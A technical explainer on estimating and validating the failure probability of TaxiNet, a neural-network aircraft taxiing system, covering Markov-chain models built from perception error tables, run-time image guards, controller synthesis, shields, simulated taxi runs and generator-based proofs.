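The more likely cause is that the original chain treats position and heading errors as independent. Suppose the aircraft is centred and points right. If TaxiNet correctly places it in the centre but estimates its heading as "left", the controller steers it past the heading limit. Multiplying the probabilities from the separate tables gives this pair of estimates a probability of 0.842 × 0.107, or 9.0%. In the joint counts, the pair occurs in 24 of at least 557 images, which is at most 4.3%. Other dangerous combinations may also be rarer than the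 separate tables imply. An engineer with access to all the images should build the joint table first, because using it instead of the separate tables may change the answer by almost a factor of two.

### A bound for any order of light and dark

An engineer often doesn't know in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore give a rule that covers any order of conditions. If the failure probability in each stretch is at most e, the probability of failure within k stretches is at most

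1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

The rule requires a condition on the starting distribution, and the engineer must first prove two things about it for every type of stretch:

1. From any start that meets the condition, the aircraft fails during the stretch with probability at most e.
2. If the aircraft survives, the distribution of its state at the end meets the condition again.

The second requirement allows the argument to be repeated for each stretch. The aircraft survives the first stretch with probability at least 1 − e. Given that it survives, its state again has an acceptable distribution, so it survives the next stretch with probability at least 1 − e, and so on.

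In the two-state example, the condition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. After a stretch, the probability of the first state among the survivors is

(0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂) / (1 − 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂).

For the permitted starts, this lies between 0.37 and 0.58, so the condition holds again. Watson and colleagues say they confirmed it with the solver Z3 for e = 0.15, but that can't be right, because the start with x₁ = 0.7 fails with probability 0.17. With e = 0.17, the rule gives 0.311 for two stretches and 0.845 for ten, while the exact worst cases are 0.301 and 0.802.

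The bound is loose because it assumes a failure probability of e in every stretch. Only runs from the worst permitted start fail that often, and runs that survive one stretch usually begin the next in a better distribution. In the example, their risk soon settles at about 0.144 per stretch.

To find a suitable condition, Watson and colleagues pick a value of e and accept every start whose failure probability is at most e in every type of stretch. This automatically satisfies the first requirement. Z3 then checks the second, and if the check fails, they try a larger e. For the dark chain alone, they tested values from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and report that the check failed only at 0.27, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30. It passed at 0.26 and below only because no starting distribution meets the condition at those values, since even the safest start in the dark fails with probability 0.265.

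For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, the procedure uses e = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.518 for two stretches, 0.839 for five and 0.974 for ten. The bound does not depend on how many stretches are dark, so ten bright stretches also get 0.974. If all the stretches are bright, a stricter starting condition with e = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.096 over ten.

The condition for mixed light is also strict. Only five of the 15 individual starting states meet it, and an aircraft that is 3 metres right of the centre line and heading straight does not. The worst of the near-centred starts in the results table does not meet it either. It fails in one dark stretch with probability 0.9 × 0.301 + 0.1 × 0.829 = 0.354. The published result for two dark stretches, 0.551, can therefore exceed the bound of 0.518 without contradicting it.

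If the length of a run is known, the engineer can get a tighter bound than the rule gives by checking every sequence of bright and dark stretches. Ten stretches have 1,024 possible sequences, and with the summaries each takes only a few small matrix multiplications to check. The rule is more useful when the length is unknown, although its bound then approaches 1 as k grows, unless e is zero. Both methods assume that the light changes only between stretches, so the stretches must be shorter if a cloud can cover the sun at any moment.

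### Computing time

Building the summaries is the slow part. For each starting state, Watson and colleagues use PRISM to compute the probability of ending in each of the 15 states and the probability of failure, which takes 240 queries for each lighting condition. Building all the TaxiNet summaries took 79.56 seconds on a laptop with a 2 GHz processor. Gurobi then computed all the worst-case results, including those for the racing car, in a total of less than 0.2 seconds.

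Without summaries, PRISM took 7.027 seconds to compute the failure probabilities for two bright stretches and 481.692 seconds for 64. The summaries therefore save time only when the sequence is long or the engineer is comparing many sequences. PRISM's algebraic method, which keeps the starting probabilities as symbols, took 6.912 seconds for one stretch and ran out of its default 1 gigabyte of memory for two. An engineer who can export the transition matrix from PRISM could avoid most of these queries, because ordinary numerical software raises a 16-by-16 matrix to the 20th power almost instantly.

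Watson and colleagues also applied the method to the simulated F1Tenth racing car, using a separate chain for each type of track segment. When the car started near the centre, the worst-case failure probability was 0.338 for four left turns, 0.069 for four right turns and zero for four straight segments.

### Joining stretches without a finite chain

The matrices fit together exactly because every stretch uses the same 15 states. Joining stretches is harder when the only model is a simulator with continuous positions and speeds. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) try joining them for a driving policy on straights, curves, intersections and roundabouts. They simulate each type of road 1,000 times and reuse the runs for any sequence of roads.

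A car's position and speed on entering an intersection differ between driving there from a straight road and starting there in a separate simulation. Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to runs whose starting position and speed are common at the end of the previous road. One of their rules forbids the car to stay slow for more than three consecutive steps. For five sequences of two to five roads, the estimated probability of obeying this rule was within 5.4 percentage points of the result from simulating the whole sequence.

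The largest published error they discuss was 11.6 percentage points, for a rule about sustained steering on a straight followed by three other roads in random order. They attribute it to a poor match between the car's state at the end of one road and its simulated starting states on the next. If the car often leaves one road in a state that the separate simulations of the next hardly cover, reweighting cannot make up for the missing runs.

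The TaxiNet chains avoid this problem, but they pass on only the aircraft's cell to the next stretch, not its exact position.

### How far to trust the bright and dark results

Separate chains need more images, because two lighting conditions and 15 states make 30 rows. The 398 far-left images are split among six of these rows, about 66 each. Watson and colleagues do not calculate confidence intervals, so the precision of the results for starts near the edge is unclear. For a centred start, the difference between 0.009 over two bright stretches and 0.301 over one dark stretch is unlikely to be due to sampling error, because those rows have over a thousand images each.

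Watson and colleagues also don't say how they sorted the images. An image taken at dusk could belong to either set, and a dark set that combines heavy cloud with night would average over two conditions that may be very different. They plan to extend the method to continuous changes. Until then, an engineer could move the dividing line a little and rebuild both chains to see how much the results change.

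Watson and colleagues warn against taking their high failure probabilities literally and expect more accurate models to give lower ones. This is plausible, since replacing three position cells with five greatly reduced the excursion probability, but they have not tested it. As with other comparisons on the same grid, the difference between bright and dark conditions is better supported than any single probability.

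A designer who accepts that contrast can retrain TaxiNet on dark images or restrict the system to good light. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), describes a way to find such a restriction for automated landing. The engineer starts with a wide range of lighting and sun angles and tries to prove the system safe for all of it. If the proof fails, the engineer shrinks the range and tries again, keeping at least one condition in which the system is known to work. This method uses contracts, which limit the perception errors, and gives a yes-or-no answer for each range. With a Markov chain for each range, the engineer could instead stop shrinking once the failure probability falls below an agreed threshold, as long as the remaining range contains enough images to fill the table.

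## Rejecting doubtful images and redesigning the controller

Limiting TaxiNet to good light excludes dark images as a group. A run-time guard works on one image at a time, and rejects those on which the network is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues built a guard for TaxiNet and added it to the Markov chain. Other researchers have used the same kind of error table to design a better controller or to block risky commands. (The failure probabilities for the guarded system, and the robot's probabilities and times further on, are calculations from published counts.)

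### Rules on neuron values

The guard uses the values that neurons inside TaxiNet produce for each image. TaxiNet has three layers before its output, with 100, 50 and 10 neurons. A tool called Prophecy took these values for 5,554 images, separate from the 11,108 used for the perception tables. It marked an image as bad if the position estimate was off by more than 1 metre or the heading estimate by more than 5 degrees. Decision-tree learning then found combinations of neuron values that occur only for bad images. One resulting rule has eight conditions, such as "neuron 85 in the first layer is at most −0.998". Of the 5,554 images, 755 met all eight conditions, and all 755 were bad.

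Păsăreanu and colleagues kept only the rules that covered more than a minimum number of images. The guard rejects a new image if it satisfies any of these rules. Checking the rules takes little extra time because the network computes the neuron values anyway. However, the engineer needs access to the network's internals, which the perception table does not require.

The guard passes 9,125 of the 11,108 test images, or 82.1%. On these, the average error falls from 1.185 to 1.07 metres and from 7.86 to 6.39 degrees. The share of images in the correct position cell rises from 62.39% to 65.78%, and in the correct heading cell from 69.99% to 76%. The gains are uneven:

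| True cell | Correct, all images | Correct, passed images |
|---|---|---|
| centre | 0.842 | 0.909 |
| near left | 0.368 | 0.439 |
| near right | 0.658 | 0.628 |
| far left | 0.254 | 0.303 |
| far right | 0.356 | 0.422 |
| heading straight | 0.675 | 0.727 |
| heading left | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| heading right | 0.516 | 0.632 |

Of the 407 near-right images removed from the table, 353 had been placed in the correct cell. The rules predict errors above 1 metre or 5 degrees, but an estimate with an error that large is often still in the correct cell. An engineer who only needs the cells could instead train the rules to predict wrong cells or, better still, wrong steering commands.

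The published position table for passed images has two small faults. It gives 2,984 correct estimates in the centre cell, but only 2,894 fits the row total and the printed probability. Its rows also add up to 9,094 images, 31 fewer than the guard passed.

### Failure probabilities with the guard

The guard acts at the start of each cycle, when the program counter `pc` is 0. The variable `v` records whether the latest image passed, and `i` counts rejections in a row. With probability 0.821 the image passes, which sets `v` to 1 and `i` back to 0, and the cycle continues. Otherwise `v` becomes 0, `i` goes up by one and the system reads the camera again. After M rejections in a row (M is ten in the published model), no line of the model applies and the run stops. The perception lines use the error rates for passed images, and the controller and movement rules stay the same.

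For N = 4, nearly every excursion still follows the path through the near-right and far-right cells. All three wrong commands on that path become less likely.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| turns right from the centre | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| steers straight in the near-right cell | 0.199 | 0.149 |
| steers straight in the far-right cell | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
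| turns too far | 1.71% | 0.76% |

The product of the three guarded probabilities is 0.39%, and the mirror-image path on the left brings the total to 0.395%. Heading failures include 0.43% by the second step, another 0.29 percentage points from runs that drift one step later, and 0.04 points from runs that reach the far-right cell first. These results use the rounded rates in the PRISM program. The unrounded counts give 0.39% for the two paths combined and 0.75% for heading failures.

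All of the improvement in the excursion probability comes from the heading estimates. The most dangerous error, estimating "left" for an aircraft that points right, falls from 10.7% to 4.8%. Changing only the heading table would lower the excursion probability from 0.91% to 0.36%, while changing only the position table would raise it to 1.01%, even though position accuracy improves. This increase occurs partly because two errors can cancel out. When TaxiNet places a centred aircraft on the right and also misreads a straight heading as "left", the controller correctly steers straight. The guard removes many of these position errors, so more of the remaining heading errors cause a wrong turn. The size of this effect depends on the assumption that the two errors are independent.

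Sampling error is unlikely to explain the lower excursion probability with the guard. If the images are independent, the approximate 95% interval is 0.80% to 1.03% without the guard and 0.33% to 0.47% with it.

### Ten new images or the same scene ten times

A guard can make a system look safe by stopping it, because a run that ends after ten rejections counts as neither an excursion nor a heading failure. A guard that rejected every image would reduce both probabilities to zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore add a third query, `P=? [ F (v=0 & i=M) ]`, which computes the probability that the system aborts.

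The published probability is tiny because the model treats every reading as a new random draw. Ten rejections in a row then have probability 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. With N = 4, the program makes four such checks, so the probability for the whole run is about 1.4 in 10 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues report a probability on the order of one in a million and take it as evidence that the fail-safe mechanism works well.

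But a second picture taken a moment later shows almost the same scene. If the scene caused the rejection, the guard will probably reject the next nine pictures too. In the extreme case, where retaking the picture never changes the result, the probability of aborting would be 17.9% at each control step. About 45% of runs would then abort within three steps and 83% within nine. The excursion probability for N = 4 would fall further, to 0.22%, but only because so many runs would stop early.

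If even one rejection in ten comes from something that stays in view, the system aborts with probability 1.8% per step, or about 15% over nine steps. The published pass rate also averages over conditions. The published accuracies imply that 57% of the test set is dark. If all the rejected images were dark, the guard would reject 31% of dark images. Ten rejections in a row in the dark would then have a probability of about 1 in 100,000, almost 300 times the pooled figure, even with a new draw each time.

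The model also keeps the aircraft still while the camera retakes the picture. At ten pictures per second, ten attempts would take a second, and an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second would travel 5 metres without a new command. That is about as long as the shortest step in the model.

An engineer can measure the persistence of rejections from recorded runs by counting how often one rejection follows another. The program then needs two rejection rates, one for the first reading and a higher one for each repeat. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the system could slow down or alert an operator after an abort. If it does so safely, a high abort probability makes the system less useful but not more dangerous.

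### Designing a controller around the errors

The TaxiNet guard discards a doubtful image. A controller could instead use the estimate but act more cautiously on it. This is the approach of DeepDECS, the method from which the TaxiNet analysis grew. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, introduced it, and Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, added a comparison with simpler controllers. The method has three stages:

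1. The engineer applies one or more checks to every labelled test input and makes a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results. Two checks give four matrices.
2. The engineer writes a Markov chain that assumes perfect perception. A program then adds the network's estimate and the check results to it. The controller in the chain has access only to these, but the chain still keeps the true class, which determines whether a run is safe.
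3. The controller's decisions remain open as parameters. A search tries different values, and PRISM computes the consequences of each. The search keeps the controllers that meet every requirement and that no other controller beats on all objectives at once.

In the first case study, a mobile robot travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving agent. The network predicts from the other agent's position and motion whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether the robot should wait or proceed. The robot must avoid a collision with probability at least 0.9 and achieve the best possible trade-off between safety and travel time. One of the checks passes a prediction if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8.

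The published counts cover 49,000 test cases.

| True situation | Check | Predicts collision | Predicts clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| on a collision course | passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| | failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| clear | passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| | failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

When the check fails in a clear situation, the prediction is right only half the time. To get the chain's probabilities, the engineer divides each count by the total for the true situation, for example 180/5,621 = 0.032. The paper's formula uses this total, but its worked example uses the total for only one check result within that situation, so the four probabilities for each situation add up to two instead of one.

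The value of the check is easy to calculate for a single waypoint. In the published model, another agent is near with probability 0.8 and is then on a collision course with probability 0.25. Travelling takes 9.95 seconds, each wait adds 5 and a collision adds 2.57. (The printed program also labels some waypoints with no other agent nearby as collisions. The calculation leaves these out.)

| With another agent near, the robot proceeds | No collision | Average time |
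|---|---|---|
| always | 80.0% | 10.5 s |
| if the prediction is "clear" | 97.2% | 12.3 s |
| if the prediction is "clear" and passes the check | 98.8% | 14.0 s |
| on 17% of "clear" predictions, chosen at random | 98.8% | 22.6 s |

The last two controllers are equally safe, but the one without the check takes 60% longer. That controller can reduce collisions further only by waiting at random, whereas the one with the check can wait when a prediction is doubtful.

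Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. The controller can ignore a useless check, and a check that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. But the theorem assumes the error rates are known exactly. In practice, each extra check divides the same test data among up to twice as many tables, and a search can pick a controller that looks good only because of sampling error. The engineer should recompute the chosen controller's failure probability on fresh data.

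In the second case study, a car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. Over a 45-minute trip, expected risk must stay at or below 100 and expected nuisance at or below 6,000, on scales defined in the model. Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as if the network were always right, and none of those met both limits.

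In the 2022 version, the average distance between the best controllers and those possible with perfect perception was 300 without any check. The confidence check reduced it to 48. A second check, which tests whether small changes to the input alter the prediction, reduced it to 78 alone, and the two together reduced it to 41. The confidence check provides most of the benefit and is also faster, taking 0.2 milliseconds per prediction, while both together take up to 110 milliseconds.

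The search took less than an hour on a laptop for the robot and five hours on five processors for the driver alerts. When Calinescu and colleagues ran the robot's controllers in a simulator, the gap between predicted and observed results shrank as journeys grew from 100 to 10,000 waypoints. That supports the calculation, but the test data came from the same simulator, so the experiment does not show what happens when conditions change. Their example of such a change is a vision system trained in summer that then has to work in snow. A follow-up, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), repeats the search during operation whenever the network is updated.

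Nobody appears to have published a DeepDECS controller for TaxiNet. The existing steering table would be a natural starting point, since it is correct under perfect perception but is applied as if every estimate were accurate.

### Blocking risky commands

The robot's controller uses only the latest prediction, whereas Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use the whole history in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the controller cannot observe the true state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Each command shifts the belief according to the movement rules, and each new estimate updates it according to the perception table.

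A shield is a filter that blocks risky commands. It uses a list of the commands that are safe in each true state, and allows a command only if the belief gives a high enough probability to states where that command is safe. Scarbro and Mangal replace each error rate with a Clopper-Pearson interval, so the shield must consider a range of beliefs and allow for the worst one.

Their two-state example shows the calculation. Before the new estimate, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The estimate just received has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible updated probability of state 1 is

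0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538,

and the highest is 0.871. If a command is safe only in state 1, a shield with a threshold of 0.5 allows it and one with a threshold of 0.6 blocks it.

With 15 states, the exact range of beliefs becomes too complicated to track, so the shield uses linear programming to compute a lower and an upper limit for each state. These limits include every possible belief but also some impossible ones, which makes the shield stricter than necessary.

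Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on the TaxiNet grid with a controller that had learnt by trial and error. Each test had 200 simulated runs of 20 steps. A run is stuck if the shield blocks every command. The table shows each shield's results at the threshold with the fewest failures, when error rates are drawn at random from the intervals.

| Shield | Fails | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
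| latest estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| one belief, from the measured rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| range of beliefs, from the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

A shield without memory prevents failures mainly by stopping almost every run, as an overactive guard does. Using a range of beliefs gives a better balance, but its advantage over a single belief is uncertain. Raising the range-based shield's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 should have made it more cautious, but its failure rate rose from 25.5% to 34%. Random variation between sets of 200 runs is a likely reason, and choosing the best threshold after seeing the results favours lucky ones. With its own threshold at 0.90, the single-belief shield failed in 36% of runs but got stuck in only 1%, so it completed more runs safely (63%). These rates can't be compared with the guard's because the controller and the number of steps are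 different.

The shield's guarantee is weak over 20 steps. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, a threshold of 0.95 guarantees that the aircraft avoids failure with probability at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the simulation, it avoided failure in 66% of runs at that threshold. Each decision took about 83 milliseconds, compared with less than 0.01 milliseconds for the single belief. The method was too slow for a model with 344 states.

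### What the network must satisfy

In a worst-case study of assumption generation, Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the weakest condition on the network's estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. The derivation uses no error rates. In the model, a failure is possible if and only if the network violates this condition.

For the published five-cell rules, such a condition can be worked out by hand if the true state is known. The first step is to list the commands that cause an immediate failure in each of the 15 states. Twelve states have at least one such command. The second step is to look for states with no safe command, because the aircraft would have to avoid those too. There are none, so it is enough to rule out estimates that lead to an immediately failing command.

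For example, when the aircraft is at the far right and pointing right, only "left" is safe, so the network must report one of three combinations: centre and pointing right, right of centre and straight, or right of centre and pointing right. Based on the published error rates, TaxiNet fails to do this for about 20% of images from that state without the guard and 12% with it.

A developer can use such conditions as targets for training and testing. They show which errors matter, while the perception table shows how often those errors occur. The conditions can also serve as a monitor during operation, but a monitor cannot observe the true state and must rely on past estimates and commands. Inferring the state this way is unrealistically easy in the TaxiNet model because the aircraft starts in a known state and every command has a fixed result, so the commands alone reveal the true cell at every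 step. On a real taxiway, wind and drift within a cell would make the inference less reliable the longer the aircraft travelled.

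## Comparing the prediction with simulated taxi runs

An excursion probability is a prediction, and an engineer can test it by letting the real network steer a simulated aircraft and counting how often it leaves the taxiway. Cleaveland and colleagues made such a comparison for their braking car in CARLA. For the TaxiNet chain, Păsăreanu and colleagues listed validation through simulations as future work, and nobody appears to have published it since. Watson and colleagues and Scarbro and colleagues also compute failure probabilities from tables of error rates. Scarbro and Mangal did simulate 20-step runs, but they drew the error rates from intervals instead of running the network on images along the way. (The sample sizes, margins of error and chain probabilities below are calculations. The simulation results are published.)

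### Setting up the test

The test needs a simulator that renders the camera's view from any position, such as the flight simulator X-Plane. The engineer can then proceed as follows:

1. Collect labelled images in the simulator and build a new perception table from them. With the published table, a mismatch might only mean that the simulator looks different from the airport where Boeing took its images.
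2. Fix the duration of a step before the first run. At 5 metres per second, three steps could last anywhere from 3.4 to 9.5 seconds and cover 14 to 47 metres of taxiway. An engineer who chooses afterwards can choose whichever duration fits.
3. Steer with the true position and heading first. Any failure in these runs comes from the controller or the aircraft, not from the network.
4. Start each real run in state (0, 0), at a random position and heading within the cell. Draw the light, weather and location afresh for each run, in the same proportions as in the images behind the table, and let them persist as they would at an airport.
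5. Run the network on each rendered image and record the true cell, the estimate and the command at every step.
6. Stop at the first error of either kind, as the chain does.

These runs should use the chain's controller table, which has three commands. If the real aircraft will have a controller that can set any steering angle, a second set of runs with that controller shows whether the chain describes the real system.

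### How many runs it takes

If p is the predicted probability and d the acceptable margin of error, the number of independent runs for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

It takes about 8,700 runs to confirm the excursion probability of 0.91% for N = 4 to within 0.2 percentage points. At 5 metres per second, that is 8 to 23 hours of simulated taxiing, depending on how long a step lasts. A thousand runs would give a margin of about 0.6 percentage points, too wide to tell 0.91% from 0.4%.

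The prediction also has a margin of error because it comes from a finite set of images. If the new table has as many images as the published one, and the images are independent, that margin is about 0.12 percentage points. Given both margins, a difference of up to about 0.23 points between the prediction and the simulated runs would be unsurprising.

Longer runs need fewer repetitions because failures are more common. At N = 10, where the chain predicts a 7.1% failure probability, about 1,000 runs achieve the same relative precision. Comparing two systems can also take fewer runs than confirming one probability precisely. The chain predicts that the run-time guard lowers the excursion probability from 0.91% to 0.40%. If that is right, 3,800 runs each with and without the guard would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

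### Comparing the cells along the way

The predicted and simulated final frequencies can match only because two errors in the prediction cancel out. Nearly every excursion at N = 4 requires three wrong commands, with probabilities 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172. If the first were half as likely and the second twice as likely, the product of the three probabilities would still be 0.91%, but the prediction would be wrong for any other horizon or starting state.

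The engineer should therefore compare the whole path. After one step, the chain puts 61% of aircraft in (0, 0), 27% in (2, 2) and 12% in (1, 1). After two steps, it puts 5.3% in (4, 2), at the far right and pointing right. With a thousand runs, the engineer can estimate the one-step shares to within about 3 percentage points and the two-step share to within about 1.4. The halved first probability would be easy to detect with these runs, because it would put only 13% of aircraft in (2, 2) after one step instead of 27%.

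The recorded commands help to locate a fault. If the first command is "right" much more or less often than predicted, position and heading errors are probably related, since errors that persist between steps cannot affect the first command. If the first command matches the predicted frequencies but later ones do not, the errors may persist between steps, or the error rate may vary within a cell.

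A further set of runs can isolate the movement rules. After each command, the engineer places the aircraft at a random point in the next cell given by the movement table, instead of letting it roll there. If these runs match the chain's prediction but free taxiing does not, the likely causes are the movement rules and the aircraft's position within its cell. If neither matches, the error is in the perception model.

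Checking only the error rates takes less simulation but tests less. For a new environment, the method of Peper and colleagues concludes with confidence 1 − γ that the environment fits the model, in which case the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. This confidence measures how well the perception and movement probabilities fit the new data, not how often complete runs fail, so it cannot replace the count of excursions.

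### What simulated taxi runs have found

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* reports the most informative published frequencies. Daniel Fremont and colleagues from the University of California and Boeing tested an earlier TaxiNet system with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions and checks each run. X-Plane rendered the images and simulated the aircraft. Boeing first supplied a network without describing its training images, so that the Berkeley team would not know its weaknesses in advance. The published numbers come from a later repeat of the experiments, using a version the team trained itself.

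Each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft started anywhere along 2,000 metres of an unnamed runway, up to 8 metres from the centre line and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The time of day varied from 6 am to 6 pm, and the weather from clear to stormy. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

The aircraft passed 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Fremont and colleagues then trained three new networks on training sets the same size as the original.

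| Network | Passed | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| before retraining | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| new images from randomly drawn conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| new images from evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| extra images from difficult parts of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

If each network had about 4,000 runs, the last two percentages correspond to about 24 and 20 runs in which the aircraft left the runway. That difference is too small to rank the two networks, but the fall from 9.1% is far larger than sampling error. Fremont and colleagues nevertheless call a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system".

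When the failed runs were repeated with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always passed, so every failure came from perception. This test is the simulated counterpart of running the chain with a perfect perception table.

The TaxiNet chain would not represent some of the causes. The original network did badly in the early morning, and the aircraft's own shadow caused it to make errors on clear afternoons. When Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. The network also steered right off the runway near an intersection, where another runway hid the markings. Starts between 1,350 and 1,500 metres were the worst affected. That range is 7.5% of the 2,000 metres, so it could account for most of the 9.1%.

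The chain's state does not include distance along the taxiway, so in the model an intersection would only raise the average error rates slightly everywhere. In reality, the errors would occur one after another at the intersection. A comparison with simulated runs would probably reveal this difference if the runs included intersections.

Retraining a network on more images of difficult places doesn't guarantee a safer system. The last network in the table, which was retrained this way, did better near the intersection but worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway. It still typically strayed several metres near the intersection. In a separate experiment, adding 20% more images to the first retrained network's training set raised its pass rate to 85% if the images were general, but lowered it to 73% if they all came from the intersection.

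VerifAI can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. After about 1,200 runs, one such search placed 79% of its starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres. Searches are good at finding weaknesses, but the share of their runs that fail is not an excursion frequency, because they favour conditions that cause failures.

No later simulation study of a taxiing network appears to report how often the aircraft left the runway in a large random sample of runs. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and colleagues simulated a different network from nine starting positions, and the aircraft stayed on the runway each time. Even if those positions were chosen at random, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

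### Why the numbers do not match up

It is a coincidence that 9.1% is ten times the chain's 0.91%. The studies differ in almost every respect that affects the result.

| | TaxiNet chain | VerifAI simulations | Katz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network input | colour, 360 × 200 pixels | X-Plane camera images | greyscale, 16 × 8 pixels |
| Location | not stated | one unnamed runway | runway 04, Grant County International Airport |
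| Limit | 8 m | 1.5 m to pass; runway edge counted separately | 10 m, the runway edge |
| Start | centred and straight | up to 8 m and 30° off | nine positions in simulation; a range of states in the proof |
| Length | N − 1 steps | 30 seconds | no fixed limit for staying on the runway |
| Steering | three commands | steering angle | steering angle |

The starting conditions alone make a large difference. If the chain's starts were spread evenly over the VerifAI ranges, a fifth of aircraft would start in each position cell, with 39% heading straight, 31% pointing left and 31% pointing right. About 1.8% would then leave the taxiway on the first step, whereas an aircraft that starts in (0, 0) cannot leave before the third step.

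The length of a run also matters. If the simulated aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second, 30 seconds would correspond to 9 to 27 steps of the chain. The chain's excursion probability after nine steps is 7.1%, not far from 9.1%, but this similarity does not show whether the chain is accurate, because the networks, starts and controllers differ.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues asked whether an aircraft could leave the runway at all, not how often it would. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

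Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The proof then has three steps:

1. Divide position and heading into 128 ranges each, which makes 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to bound the steering angle over every position and heading in the cell and every permitted value of the two extra numbers.
3. Calculate every cell the aircraft could reach with those angles, and repeat from there.

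If no path from a cell leads off the runway, every start in that cell is safe for every image the generator can produce. If some path does, the result is inconclusive, because that path may be physically impossible. The inconclusive starts on the runway were near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

This method allows the worst generated image at every step, so it covers errors that persist for the whole run and does not need errors to be independent. Because it has no error rates, it cannot rank two networks by how often they fail if both have inconclusive cells.

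Katz and colleagues simplified the system to make the proof feasible. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* notes that they shrank colour images of 360 by 200 pixels to 16 by 8 in greyscale, and replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. They also restricted the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because values near −1 and 1 often produced faulty images. This removes 36% of the possible combinations, though they report little loss of image quality. They left other weather and times of day for future work.

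The proof's reliability depends on how well the generator reproduces real camera images. To test the generator, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. The worst match had a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line. This test can compare generators, but it cannot show that a generator covers scenes missing from the training set, such as those with an intersection or a shadow.

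Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, built a more accurate generator for the same taxiing problem. Its extra inputs are physical quantities with stated ranges, so it is clearer which conditions a proof covers. It has almost the same number of parameters as the simplified GAN, about 231,000, but its typical pixel error on new images is 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the GAN. Akinwande and colleagues tested only image quality on the taxiing problem and ran their new proofs on emergency braking. They acknowledge that the guarantees hold for the generated images, and that no formal result connects these to a real camera.

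A Markov chain gives a failure probability for average images, if its grid, movement rules and independence assumptions hold. Simulation gives a failure frequency for the actual network in the conditions sampled, along with examples of failures. A proof with generated images can rule out failure from a range of starting states, but only for images the generator can produce.

### What to look for in a published result

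A reader given an excursion probability should ask for six things. The last column shows what Păsăreanu and colleagues provide for the TaxiNet chain.

| Item | What the authors should provide | TaxiNet chain |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | cell boundaries, movement rules and results for a finer grid with the same step duration | boundaries and rules, but no finer grid |
| Data source | where, when and in what light the camera took the images, how many there are per cell, and whether the network trained on any | 11,108 images from Boeing with counts per cell, but no places or times |
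| Horizon | number and duration of steps, starting state, and which errors end a run | everything except the duration |
| Intervals | a confidence interval for the failure probability that allows for related images | intervals for N = 4 only, assuming independent images |
| Dependence test | a check for related position and heading errors, and for errors that persist between steps | none; the model treats position and heading errors as independent |
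| Simulation check | excursion and cell frequencies from the same starting state, with the number of runs | none; listed as future work |
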